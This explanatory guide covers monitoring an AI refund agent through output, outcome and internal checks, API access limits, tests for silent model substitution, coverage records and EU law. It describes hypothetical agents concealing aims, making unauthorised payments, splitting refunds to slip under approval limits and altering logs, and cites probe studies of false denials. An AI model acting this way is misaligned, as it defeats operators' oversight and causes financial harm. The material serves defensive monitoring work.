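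A late check is also useless if nobody acts on what it finds. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team noticed some of its agents communicating without authorisation in late May 2026 but did not recognise the significance of this. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Every type of flag therefore needs a named person to handle it and a next step for them to take.

### When the layers disagree

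For the refund agent, the operator could write down the next steps like this:

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Output passes, outcome fails | The agent did more than it reported; a retry paid twice; another process made the entry; the list of permitted changes is incomplete | Keep the money on hold, trace the entry to the run that requested it, and look for its authorisation |
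| Outcome passes, internals flag | The topic set off the probe; the agent considered something and rejected it; it changed or concealed something outside the ledger | Compare the other systems the agent can write to, read the full transcript, and try the probe on similar harmless tickets |
| Output flags alone | The judge is wrong; the agent told the customer something false; it planned an action that it never took | Check the flagged statement against the policy and correct the message if necessary |
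| A layer returns no result | A timeout, a blocked request, a missing log or a pending payment | Retry, keep the affected action on hold, and send it to a person if the retry fails |

In the first pattern, the operator shouldn't rely on the agent's answer about whether the entry was authorised, because that answer is only more output. If the payment was legitimate and the list omitted it, someone other than the agent should correct the list. If the payment was unauthorised, the operator should search earlier runs for the same error. The judge passed this run, so its past verdicts give little reassurance about similar runs.

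When only the internal signals raise a flag, a correct ledger settles claim B but not claim C. Under the invented error rates, such a flag is usually a false alarm, so reversing a correct refund would be an overreaction. Dismissing the flag because the agent's words look innocent would also be a mistake. *Telling FIBS* compared two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A text monitor could not have told the two models apart using the denial alone. With the reasoning text removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

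If only the output check raises a flag, that flag is the weakest evidence of a bad payment, but it may be the only possible evidence of a false statement. For example, if the agent told the customer the wrong payment date, the ledger will still be correct and the agent may have concealed nothing. The operator should therefore identify which claim the flag concerns before treating passes from the other layers as evidence against it.

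### When a check returns no result

An operator who treats a missing result as a pass will underestimate the chance that a run is bad, because one of the checks was never completed. In the invented case, about 1 in 3,800 runs that pass all three layers is bad. When the ledger comparison times out and the other two layers pass, about 1 in 780 is bad, even if timeouts are equally common on good and bad runs.

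Timeouts may not be equally common in good and bad runs. An agent that makes many unauthorised payments has a longer run with more entries to compare, so the comparison is more likely to time out and return no result. If 5% of bad runs and 1% of good ones time out, a timeout has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the chance that the run is bad to about 1 in 160.

*Telling FIBS* tested several models as text monitors through their providers' interfaces, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The providers blocked so many requests that these monitors did worse than the best open-weight ones. Filters presumably block alarming transcripts more often than ordinary ones, so the missing verdicts would tend to be for the runs that most need checking.

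Counting missing results as passes also rewards whatever causes them. Kramár and colleagues used an automated search to write difficult test prompts, and at first they scored a missing response as a success for the search. The search sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure. An operator who tunes an agent to raise its pass rate could create the same problem without noticing, by favouring versions of the agent that make the checks time out.

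When a service fails, the response should depend on which result is missing, since stopping every refund would be excessive. Without the judge's verdict, the operator can release the money after the ledger comparison and delay only the message to the customer. Without a probe reading, small refunds could still go ahead, with a note that the run has no internal evidence for claim C. Without the ledger comparison, nothing else adequately supports claim B, so the payment service should extend the hold when the four hours run out.

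## What an operator can see through an API

A company that hosts its own model can train a probe and set the probe's threshold. Many companies instead use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's servers and receive replies. These companies have most of the output layer but not the internal layer. The refund operator can still compare the ledger before and after each run, so the outcome layer is unaffected.

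### Levels of access

Seth and Sankarapu use a five-level scale of access to a model, taken from an earlier taxonomy:

1. Behavioural access means sending inputs and reading the replies.
2. Outside-the-box access adds documents about the model.
3. Grey-box access adds part of the model's internals.
4. White-box access covers all of the internals, including the weights.
5. State-embedded access is the deepest, and presumably means that government staff work inside the developer.

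An API-only operator is at the second level, because it can query the model and read whatever the provider publishes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) defines the levels differently. Its grey-box level includes hidden activations, but also the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, which some APIs return.

A model computes those probabilities from its final activation, so strictly speaking they are an internal signal. They show how close the agent came to writing a different word, but not why it paid two extra accounts. They can also reveal details of a model's design. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites work that used them to find the length of a proprietary model's activation vectors.

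Professional evaluators often have little more access than this. Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that laws and standards seem to assume with the access that groups such as METR and UK AISI routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. In all seven of their main cases, evaluators had too little access to check every claim.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic return

The table is based mainly on OpenAI's *Create a model response*, as of 10 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as of 24 November 2026. An operator that uses Google's Gemini can fill in the same rows from Google's documentation.

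| What the API returns | OpenAI, 10 September 2026 | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and tool calls | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | An encrypted copy on request; a summary (undated page) | A summary |
| Token probabilities | On request | None in the sample responses |
| Model identifier | Model name, sometimes with a date (undated page) | Name of the model that answered, and a record of any switch |
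| Safety-classifier results | Refusals and pending checks on computer use; moderation scores on request (undated page) | Refusals, usually with a category |
| Signals from the model's middle layers | None listed | None listed |

Reviewers cannot use the encrypted reasoning, which is provided so that the operator's software can pass it back to the model on the next turn. The open-weight gpt-oss models return their raw reasoning, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for OpenAI's hosted models "for the time being".

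An operator might try to bypass the restriction by telling the refund agent to copy its reasoning into a field of each tool call. Anthropic's classifiers can block the request as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, and Anthropic bills for the refusal. The operator can still ask for a short explanation or a list of the actions taken, which a judge can check like any other output.

Mitiga's *J-Space, Ten Weeks On*, a vendor post from September 2026, also reports "still no feed" of J-lens data from the AI companies. A refusal may be the closest Anthropic's customers get to an internal signal, since Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic classifiers that include a probe. But the customer receives a category, such as cyber harm or biological harm, with no score. None of the named categories covers an agent that conceals its actions from the operator.

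Safety checks can also remove evidence from the output layer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may delay a reply while it runs further checks, and return nothing if they fail. If this happens after the refund agent has paid a customer, the ledger will show the payment but the operator will have no report to compare with it. The operator should therefore count an empty reply as a missing result, not as evidence that the agent did something wrong. Similarly, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of an extra check is not in itself a finding that the user broke OpenAI's rules.

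### When the model behind the name changes

The error rates an operator measures for a judge on one model's output may not hold for another model's. The operator therefore needs to know which model is answering, and can't confirm this from the model name in the request alone.

An operator can see some switches between models. If a classifier declines a request to Claude, an operator who has turned on Anthropic's fallback option gets an answer from a different Claude model, with a block that marks the switch. For about an hour afterwards, the API can send the rest of that conversation straight to the second model. These later replies lack the block, but the response still names the model that wrote them. An operator who logs only the model requested will attribute the second model's errors to the first.

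Switching models in the middle of a reply creates a further risk for agents. When a classifier interrupts a streamed reply, the second model continues from the text alone, without the tool requests the first model already made. If the operator's software carries out requests as they arrive, the second model might request a refund that has already gone through. The ledger comparison would catch the duplicate.

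OpenAI also documents some routing in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when traffic looks like a high cybersecurity risk, monitors send it to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. The API uses different safeguards, according to the company's *Cybersecurity checks*, so API customers can't infer from this what happens to their own requests.

A provider can also make changes without warning, such as altering the weights, reducing the numerical precision to save money, changing a hidden system prompt, or moving the model to different hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from 2025. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The version of Grok on the social network X had three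 incidents involving altered system prompts, and its developer blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees.

The evidence can also change while the model stays the same. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that one type of reasoning summary had started coming back empty, and another user reproduced the problem on three models. The other summary types still worked. A monitor that treated an empty summary as a pass would have flagged fewer problems from that date.

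Some sellers are dishonest about which model they provide. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its replies matched those of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open-weight model. The match is based on a statistical fingerprint, not an inspection of the seller's servers. Buying directly from the developer should avoid this fraud, but not the unannounced changes.

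### Tests that detect a change

The cheapest test uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities. The 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" to the model many times, asks for one token in reply, and averages each candidate token's log-probability. It then repeats this later and takes the average difference:

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

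Suppose one token's average moves from −0.40 to −0.55 and another's from −1.30 to −1.15, so S is 0.15. The readings vary even when nothing has changed, because each request shares hardware with other people's requests. To see whether 0.15 is unusual, the operator shuffles the readings between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least that much.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. The AUROC was 0.915, and hourly testing would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions gave an AUROC of 0.878 and would cost $332. The confidence intervals overlap, so the cost saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

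They then monitored 189 live endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of these, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the 3/n rule, that is consistent with up to about 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year, so an operator can't assume a model will stay the same for several years.

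Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a way to detect model changes without them, using only the output text. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens, and at temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable one. For some prompts, however, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and hardware noise determine which one appears. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that only one of the two tokens appears.

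The operator sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different first words. The test then sends five of these prompts three times each. If two first words are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same word all three times with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so testing a single prompt would raise many false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000 if they are independent.

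This method reached an AUROC of 0.90 on altered models at a cost of $2.20 a year. On 53 live endpoints over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had started sending requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. The test failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because it relies on the first word the model generates. The study also used inexpensive endpoints, so its results are weak evidence about flagship models.

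Both tests can detect a change, but neither shows whether it matters for refunds. The operator can find out by rerunning a fixed set of labelled tickets. Suppose the set has 200 tickets, the agent normally fails on 2% of them, and the operator investigates whenever it fails on at least nine. An unchanged model would trigger an investigation in about 2% of runs, and a model that failed on 5% of tickets would trigger one in about two-thirds of runs. The two shorter tests can run every hour, and a positive result can prompt this longer one.

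### Tests for partial substitution

A provider could also send only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, test for this by running the advertised model themselves and measuring how surprising it finds each reply. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely words score high. Each reply gets a standardised score:

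z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An honest provider may use a different temperature or other settings, which shift the scores of the whole batch. The test finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold set using many legitimate configurations.

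The test flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. At that rate, an operator who ran it weekly would get three or four false alarms a year, though most endpoints did much better. How often it caught a dishonest provider depended on the substitute. These results are for a provider that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but sends 10% of 200 requests elsewhere:

| Substitute | Caught with short replies | Caught with replies of up to 400 tokens |
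|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

Two older tests, adapted to the same conditions, caught none of the 10% substitutions that Mei and colleagues tried them on. Doubling the number of requests raises the catch rate in most cases. For the third-party copy of the previous release, the rate with short replies rises from 33% to 62%. In the last case, it stays near zero.

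A pass is weak evidence against substitution if the likely substitute is closely related to the expected model. For the third-party copy with short replies, the likelihood ratio of a pass (substitute versus genuine model) is about 0.67 / 0.965, or 0.69. For a model from another family, it is close to zero. The test can also flag changes other than substitution. It flagged an endpoint that adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, and an operator would probably want to know about the added prompt too.

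The test's main limitation is that it needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check GPT-6 Astra or Claude, whose weights only the developer and its partners hold. A customer of a closed model can detect that something has changed, but has to trust the provider about what it is now serving.

A provider could also try to evade these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the real model. Test requests are harder to recognise if they resemble ordinary traffic, which is another reason to use real refund tickets and spread them out over time.

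### What can stand in for internal evidence

An operator without activations has several alternatives, but they provide different things:

| Alternative | What it provides |
|---|---|
| The provider's system card | Evidence about the model in general |
| Outside evaluations | Evidence about the model in general |
| A contract under which the provider monitors activations and reports flags | Internal evidence about this deployment, if the provider does both |
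| An open-weight model run on the same tickets | Internal evidence about a different model |
| Wider outcome checks | Limits on damage, and outcome evidence about this deployment |
| Narrower permissions | Limits on damage |

A system card can include internal evidence that no customer could collect. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, used the J-lens. But the auditors examined the model before release, using prompts and tools different from those of the operator's agent. Tlaie and Farrell point out that the same model can behave very differently from one application to another.

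Outside evaluations are more independent, but they mostly rely on the same behavioural access a customer has. Tlaie and Farrell propose that evaluators should be able to run any analysis on a provider's model without copying its weights. An independent party could then test a probe, although the results would still describe the model in general. An operator could instead hire evaluators to test its own refund agent, but they would see no activations.

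An operator could get internal evidence about its own runs only through its contract with the provider. A promise that the provider "monitors for misalignment" isn't enough. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists misalignment monitoring among the company's safeguards, but a customer would need to know whether the monitor uses text or activations, how often it misses misalignment, and whether the provider tells the customer about flags.

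How much an operator can infer from the absence of a flag depends on the provider's reporting as well as the check's accuracy. The invented internal check misses 40% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the provider reports every flag, hearing nothing about a run has a likelihood ratio of 0.40. If it reports only half of them, the ratio rises to 0.70, because 70% of bad runs now produce no report. If it never reports flags, the ratio is 1 and silence provides no evidence, however accurate the check is.

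Running an open-weight model such as gpt-oss on the same tickets lets the operator use all three layers, but on a different model. A low probe reading on the open-weight model is almost no evidence of whether Claude or GPT-6 Astra is concealing something. The comparison is more useful for finding problems that don't depend on the model. If the ticketing system attaches the wrong account number, both models may refund the wrong person, and the operator can check whether any of the three layers detects the error. If internal evidence is essential and the open-weight model is good enough at refunds, the operator could deploy it on its own hardware instead of using the API.

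Extending outcome checks to every system the agent can write to can reveal more concealed actions, but not an aim that the agent hasn't acted on. Narrower permissions provide no evidence about the agent, but they have an advantage when the operator can't be sure which model is answering, because limits such as a cap on refunds and a four-hour hold still work if the provider replaces the model overnight.

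## Recording the layers that are missing

The coverage record is the operator's written statement of which claims each layer supports, which layers are missing and what follows from their absence. It lists each missing layer next to the limit it explains, so that anyone who wants to raise the limit can see why it was set. The people who deploy an agent through an API may know that they have no internal evidence, but a manager who wants the agent to issue larger refunds six months later may not know this without the record.

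### The record for the refund agent

The figures, dates and job titles in this record are invented, and the error rates come from the earlier examples.

| Field | Claim A: replies and reports are accurate and within policy | Claim B: the ledger changed as authorised and nowhere else | Claim C: the agent is not concealing aims or actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Supported, with a known miss rate | Supported, except where the ticket has the wrong account number | Not assessed |
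| Layer | Output | Outcome | Internals |
| Evidence held, with date | Model judge tested on 400 labelled runs, 2 November 2026: misses 20%, false alarms 10% | Ledger comparison on every run; missed 40 of 200 planted errors, 9 November 2026 | None from this agent's runs |
| Evidence missing | The model's full reasoning | A check of account numbers against the customer database | Activations, and a detector with a known miss rate for concealment |
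| Reason | The provider returns only a summary | Nobody has built the check | The API returns no activations, and no such detector exists |
| Who could supply it | The provider | The operator's data team | The provider has the activations; the detector needs more research |
| What stands in for it | People read 200 passed replies a month | Complaints from customers whose refund never came | Wider outcome checks and narrow permissions |
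| Remaining risk | About 1 passed reply in 220 is wrong | About 1 passed run in 580 is bad | Probability unknown; loss of up to 15,000 a day |
| Limit on use | A person reads flagged replies before they go out | Staff handle tickets that arrive by email | A person approves any refund above 100; the payment service stops at 15,000 a day |
| Owner | Head of customer support | Head of payments | Chief operating officer |
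| Events that force a review | New model or judge; change of policy | Change to the ledger or ticketing system; a refund to the wrong customer | New model; new permission; an offer of internal monitoring; 1 March 2027 at the latest |

The limit for claim B assumes that the wrong account numbers come from emailed tickets, where the ticketing system has to infer which account the customer means. Customers who log in before submitting a ticket supply their own number. The figure of 1 in 580 is the earlier two-layer estimate with a 15% shared blind spot. Using the three-layer figure of 1 in 3,800 would count a check that this operator doesn't have.

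The record lists two reasons why Claim C lacks evidence because they have different remedies. The operator might get some internal signals through a contract, but nobody yet knows how often any detector misses strategic deception. If the record listed only the API's limits, a reader would reasonably assume that better access would settle the claim.

The operator should also ask the provider for the missing evidence and record the date and the answer. Some of it may still be recoverable later, because anyone who has the weights can approximately recompute the activations by running a saved transcript through the same model. The operator should therefore keep full transcripts, the exact model name and any encrypted reasoning. If the company later disputes a run, the provider could then examine it, as long as it still has that version of the model and agrees to help.

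The operator can estimate the possible loss even without a probability for claim C. Suppose the agent issues 300 refunds a day, averaging 40 each, or 12,000 in total. A daily limit of 15,000 leaves room for a busy day. If unauthorised refunds passed every other check and could be found only by reconciling with the bank's records, reconciling daily would limit the loss to about 15,000. With the three-week schedule in Bosch's example, the loss could reach 315,000.

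The approval threshold wouldn't achieve this alone, because an agent could split a refund of 500 into five of 100. Approval is also of little use if the approver sees only the agent's explanation, so the approval screen should show the ticket and the original charge. Neither limit stops the agent from revealing one customer's details to another, so if it can read other customers' files, the record needs a further limit.

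The owner has to be someone with the authority to act. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It asks instead for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the conditions for stepping in, the escalation route and a record of what happened.

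### How auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors have set rules for what to write when they can't get evidence. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, separates two questions. The auditor first asks whether the evidence shows an error in the accounts or is simply unavailable. The next question is whether the effects could be pervasive, which broadly means that they could extend beyond particular items or affect a substantial part of the accounts. The answers determine the opinion, as long as the matter is material, or important enough to report:

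| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor endorses the accounts apart from a stated matter. When the problem is missing evidence, the auditor has to use the phrase "except for the possible effects of" that matter and explain why the evidence is missing. A disclaimer means that the auditor expresses no opinion, whereas an adverse opinion means that the auditor has the evidence and concludes that the accounts are wrong.

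*Limitation on the scope of the audit*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, gives the example of an auditor appointed after a company has counted its stock. The auditor can no longer watch the count, and no other procedure can establish what was in the warehouse. If the possible error is confined to stock, the auditor qualifies the opinion and names stock as the exception.

The refund agent is a similar case as long as its permissions are narrow. The operator can support a statement that refunds are correct, subject to the known miss rate and except for possible effects of concealment that the ledger comparison would not reveal. An agent that can delete backups and change its own logs is different, because concealment could also undermine the evidence for the other claims. An auditor would call that gap pervasive and decline to give an opinion. Besides limiting the damage, narrowing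 the agent's permissions therefore lets the operator make a useful statement about the rest of the system.

Auditors have to try to get missing evidence before they report that it is missing. If the company's management restricts the audit in a way that would probably lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, IAASA requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor normally tells the people who oversee management and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows it, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

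The refund operator can follow the same sequence, but it has less power over a model provider than an auditor has over a client. An auditor's withdrawal seriously embarrasses a company, while a provider with millions of customers would barely notice if one of them decided not to deploy a refund agent. The operator can still control what it lets the agent do.

### Leaving a supplier out of scope

Companies that run services for others often commission an independent report on their controls, such as who can access the data. A supplier that the auditor hasn't visited may do much of the work. AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, defines two ways to handle this. The inclusive method includes the supplier's controls in the examination. The carve-out method describes what the supplier does but excludes its controls.

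METR commissioned a report of this type, *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), on the platform where it evaluates AI models. The report carves out Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. The auditor, Insight Assurance, states that it did not examine Amazon's services or evaluate Amazon's controls. It concludes that METR's controls were suitably designed, provided that Amazon applied the controls that METR's design assumes.

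The refund operator could carve out the model provider in the same way. It would name the provider, describe the service and list its assumptions, for example that the provider serves the model it advertises. It would also state that it has not examined the model's internals.

Under a carve-out, the company must still supervise the supplier. AUASB's definition keeps the company's monitoring of the supplier within the scope of the examination. *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Schneider Downs, likewise calls for the description to cover how the company monitors its supplier. METR reviews Amazon's attestation reports and carries out a risk analysis at least once a year. The refund operator's monitoring would include running the hourly tests for model changes and reading each new system card.

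The comparison with Amazon is weaker when it comes to independent auditing. A company that carves out a hosting supplier can usually read an independent auditor's report on that supplier. *Reviewing third party SOC reports*, a 2025 guide from Deloitte, lists questions for readers of these reports, including whether the report covers the right period, whether the auditor found exceptions, and which further suppliers matter. A model provider's system card is mostly the provider's account of its own tests, so an operator that carves out the model's internals may be excluding something that no independent party has examined.

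These reports also distinguish between how a control is designed and whether it works in practice. A type 1 report, like METR's, covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period. The refund operator's written list of permitted changes is evidence of design, while the comparison's results on planted errors and its log of live runs are evidence of operation. Both need dates, because a test from before the last model change may no longer apply.

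### Separating what is tested, relied on and unknown

"The model is safe according to its provider" is weak wording for a coverage record. It doesn't identify the claim, the test or the version of the model, and by using it the operator endorses work it hasn't checked. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that can't support the claim. This claim is probably fragile on both counts, because the operator can't repeat the provider's tests and those tests didn't cover this agent. A fragile claim can still be true, but people treat it as better supported than it is.

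Better wording separates what the operator tested, what it relied on someone else for, and what nobody knows:

| Weak wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| The model is safe according to its provider. | Tested: the agent's replies and ledger entries. Relied on: the provider's system card, which describes the model before release. Unknown: whether this agent conceals aims or actions. |
| No deception detected. | Nobody has examined this agent's activations for deception. |
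| The provider monitors for misalignment. | The provider states that it monitors for misalignment. It has not told the operator whether it would report a flag. |
| All refunds are verified. | A ledger comparison covers every refund. It missed 40 of 200 planted errors on 9 November 2026. |

"No deception detected" is the most misleading of the four, because it is literally true of an operator that never looked.

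### When one gap determines the overall rating

An operator with three verdicts will eventually have to answer someone who wants only one. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a rule for this. Their framework is for outside assessors, who interview the people involved with an AI system, collect data, code and documents, and give the system one of four ratings:

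1. The assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline industry expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The report template divides a system's life into five stages, from its original purpose to its monitoring after release, with 41 subcategories. The assessor grades each subcategory for both process and outcome. If inadequate access prevents the assessor from rating a subcategory, the whole stage gets a 1. If any stage gets a 1, so does the whole system.

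Under this rule, the refund agent would almost certainly get a 1, even with excellent ledger checks. The template requires information about the data behind the model and how its developers chose and tested it, and an operator with only API access can't provide most of it. The rule is harsh, but an average would be worse, because 40 good grades would hide the one item that nobody could grade.

The scale also ranks a system that nobody could examine below one that an assessor examined and found deficient. Auditors don't rank a disclaimer of opinion against an adverse opinion. The ranking makes sense as an incentive, because a company with something to hide would refuse access if refusing earned a better rating than failing. In an API-only deployment, however, the operator gets the low rating even though the provider controls access.

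Three of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed suggested changes for companies that use another firm's model, such as adding a role for integrators or skipping and replacing some stages. Skipping stages would make the assessment practical, but the rating could then fail to show that evidence is missing. An assessor who skips the model's development should at least state that the assessment excludes it.

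The access problem also affected the framework's own trials. Kim and colleagues applied the framework to a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency. They interviewed 11 people about the two systems but did not collect the data, performance results or documentation that the outcome grades depend on. If a missing outcome grade is enough to make a subcategory unratable, both systems would get a 1 on that evidence. The trials are therefore better evidence that interviews can reveal problems than that the full rating works.

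For the refund agent, the single overall answer should be "not assessed" whenever the question includes concealment. The three separate verdicts are more useful, but the operator shouldn't use the good ones to soften that answer. Under a similar IAASA rule, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. The operator can avoid this contradiction by making no claim about the agent as a whole and stating only what it can support about replies and refunds.

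### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives some operators a right to information from their model provider. It imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind most agents. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which presents the Act as of 27 July 2026, summarises two sets of documentation these providers must keep.

The first is for regulators. *Article 53* requires it to cover the model's training and testing and the results of its evaluation, and the provider must give it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The second is for companies that build the model into their own AI systems. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this second set must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to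 meet their own duties under the Act. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, starting with the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and interaction with other software. The provider's trade secrets and confidential business information remain protected.

The refund operator probably qualifies for the second set. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a legal blog, explains that an organisation that puts its own brand on a chatbot counts as the provider of an AI system, even when another company supplies the model. The operator can therefore ask for the documentation and cite it, with its date, as something it relied on. It shouldn't expect the evaluation results that the model's provider prepares for regulators.

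Companies that use high-risk AI systems will have further duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists following the system's instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, and keeping logs for at least six months. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties but left others in place. These are the dates in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026):

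| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of model documentation | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of AI systems, including own-brand chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight, monitoring and logs | Users of high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
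| Oversight, monitoring and logs | Users of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Refunds are not among the high-risk areas that Legal 500 lists, so the logging duty probably won't apply to this agent. A company that used a similar agent to decide who gets credit would have to prepare for it.

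Even then, the duty would not cover the model's activations. *Article 26*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits the duty to logs that the system generates automatically and "to the extent such logs are under their control". An API-only operator controls its own requests, replies and tool-call logs. It could comply fully by keeping these for six months and still have no record that internal evidence was missing.

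None of these provisions appears to require an operator to state that it has no internal evidence. Other jurisdictions seem no stricter. Seth and Sankarapu examined seven laws and guidelines, from the EU, California, Singapore, South Korea, India, the Council of Europe and the OECD, and classified the evidence each generally accepts as behavioural, sometimes with documentation. They also note that the EU Act requires human overseers of high-risk systems to interpret the output correctly, but sets no standard for how faithful an explanation must be. A coverage record that explicitly lists missing internal evidence is therefore good practice that goes beyond what the law requires.

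### Whether the record becomes boilerplate

One objection is that operators will write the record once and copy it into every project. "Internals: not assessed, API access only" is true of thousands of deployments, and a reader who sees it often will skip it. The carve-out in METR's report uses standard wording of this kind. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* warns that generic descriptions of tests in such reports may mean the auditor's testing was shallow or poorly tailored, though KPMG sells these audits and has an interest in making cheaper competitors look careless. Kim and colleagues worry that companies could use their framework for "performative compliance", and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would help.

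The best reply is to require every gap to change a permission, a limit or a review date. The operator can test this by asking whether the payment service would be configured the same way without the record's column for claim C. If it would, the column is boilerplate. The column in the refund record passes this test because it contains the only reason for the approval threshold and the daily limit.

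Operators can satisfy this requirement with token changes. An approval threshold of 10,000 is a limit, but it restricts little when the average refund is 40. A better test is how much loss the limits would allow, and whether the owner would sign for that amount. The chief operating officer who signs for 15,000 a day has accepted a specific risk, which is harder to do without thinking than approving a paragraph about access. How often the threshold stops a refund is a poor test, because a sensible threshold may rarely affect honest work.

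A review date is the weakest of the three responses because it can pass without anyone noticing. The operator can enforce it by having the permission expire on that date. If nobody has reviewed claim C by 1 March 2027, the payment service lowers the approval threshold from 100 to zero, so a person has to approve every refund until the claim is reviewed.
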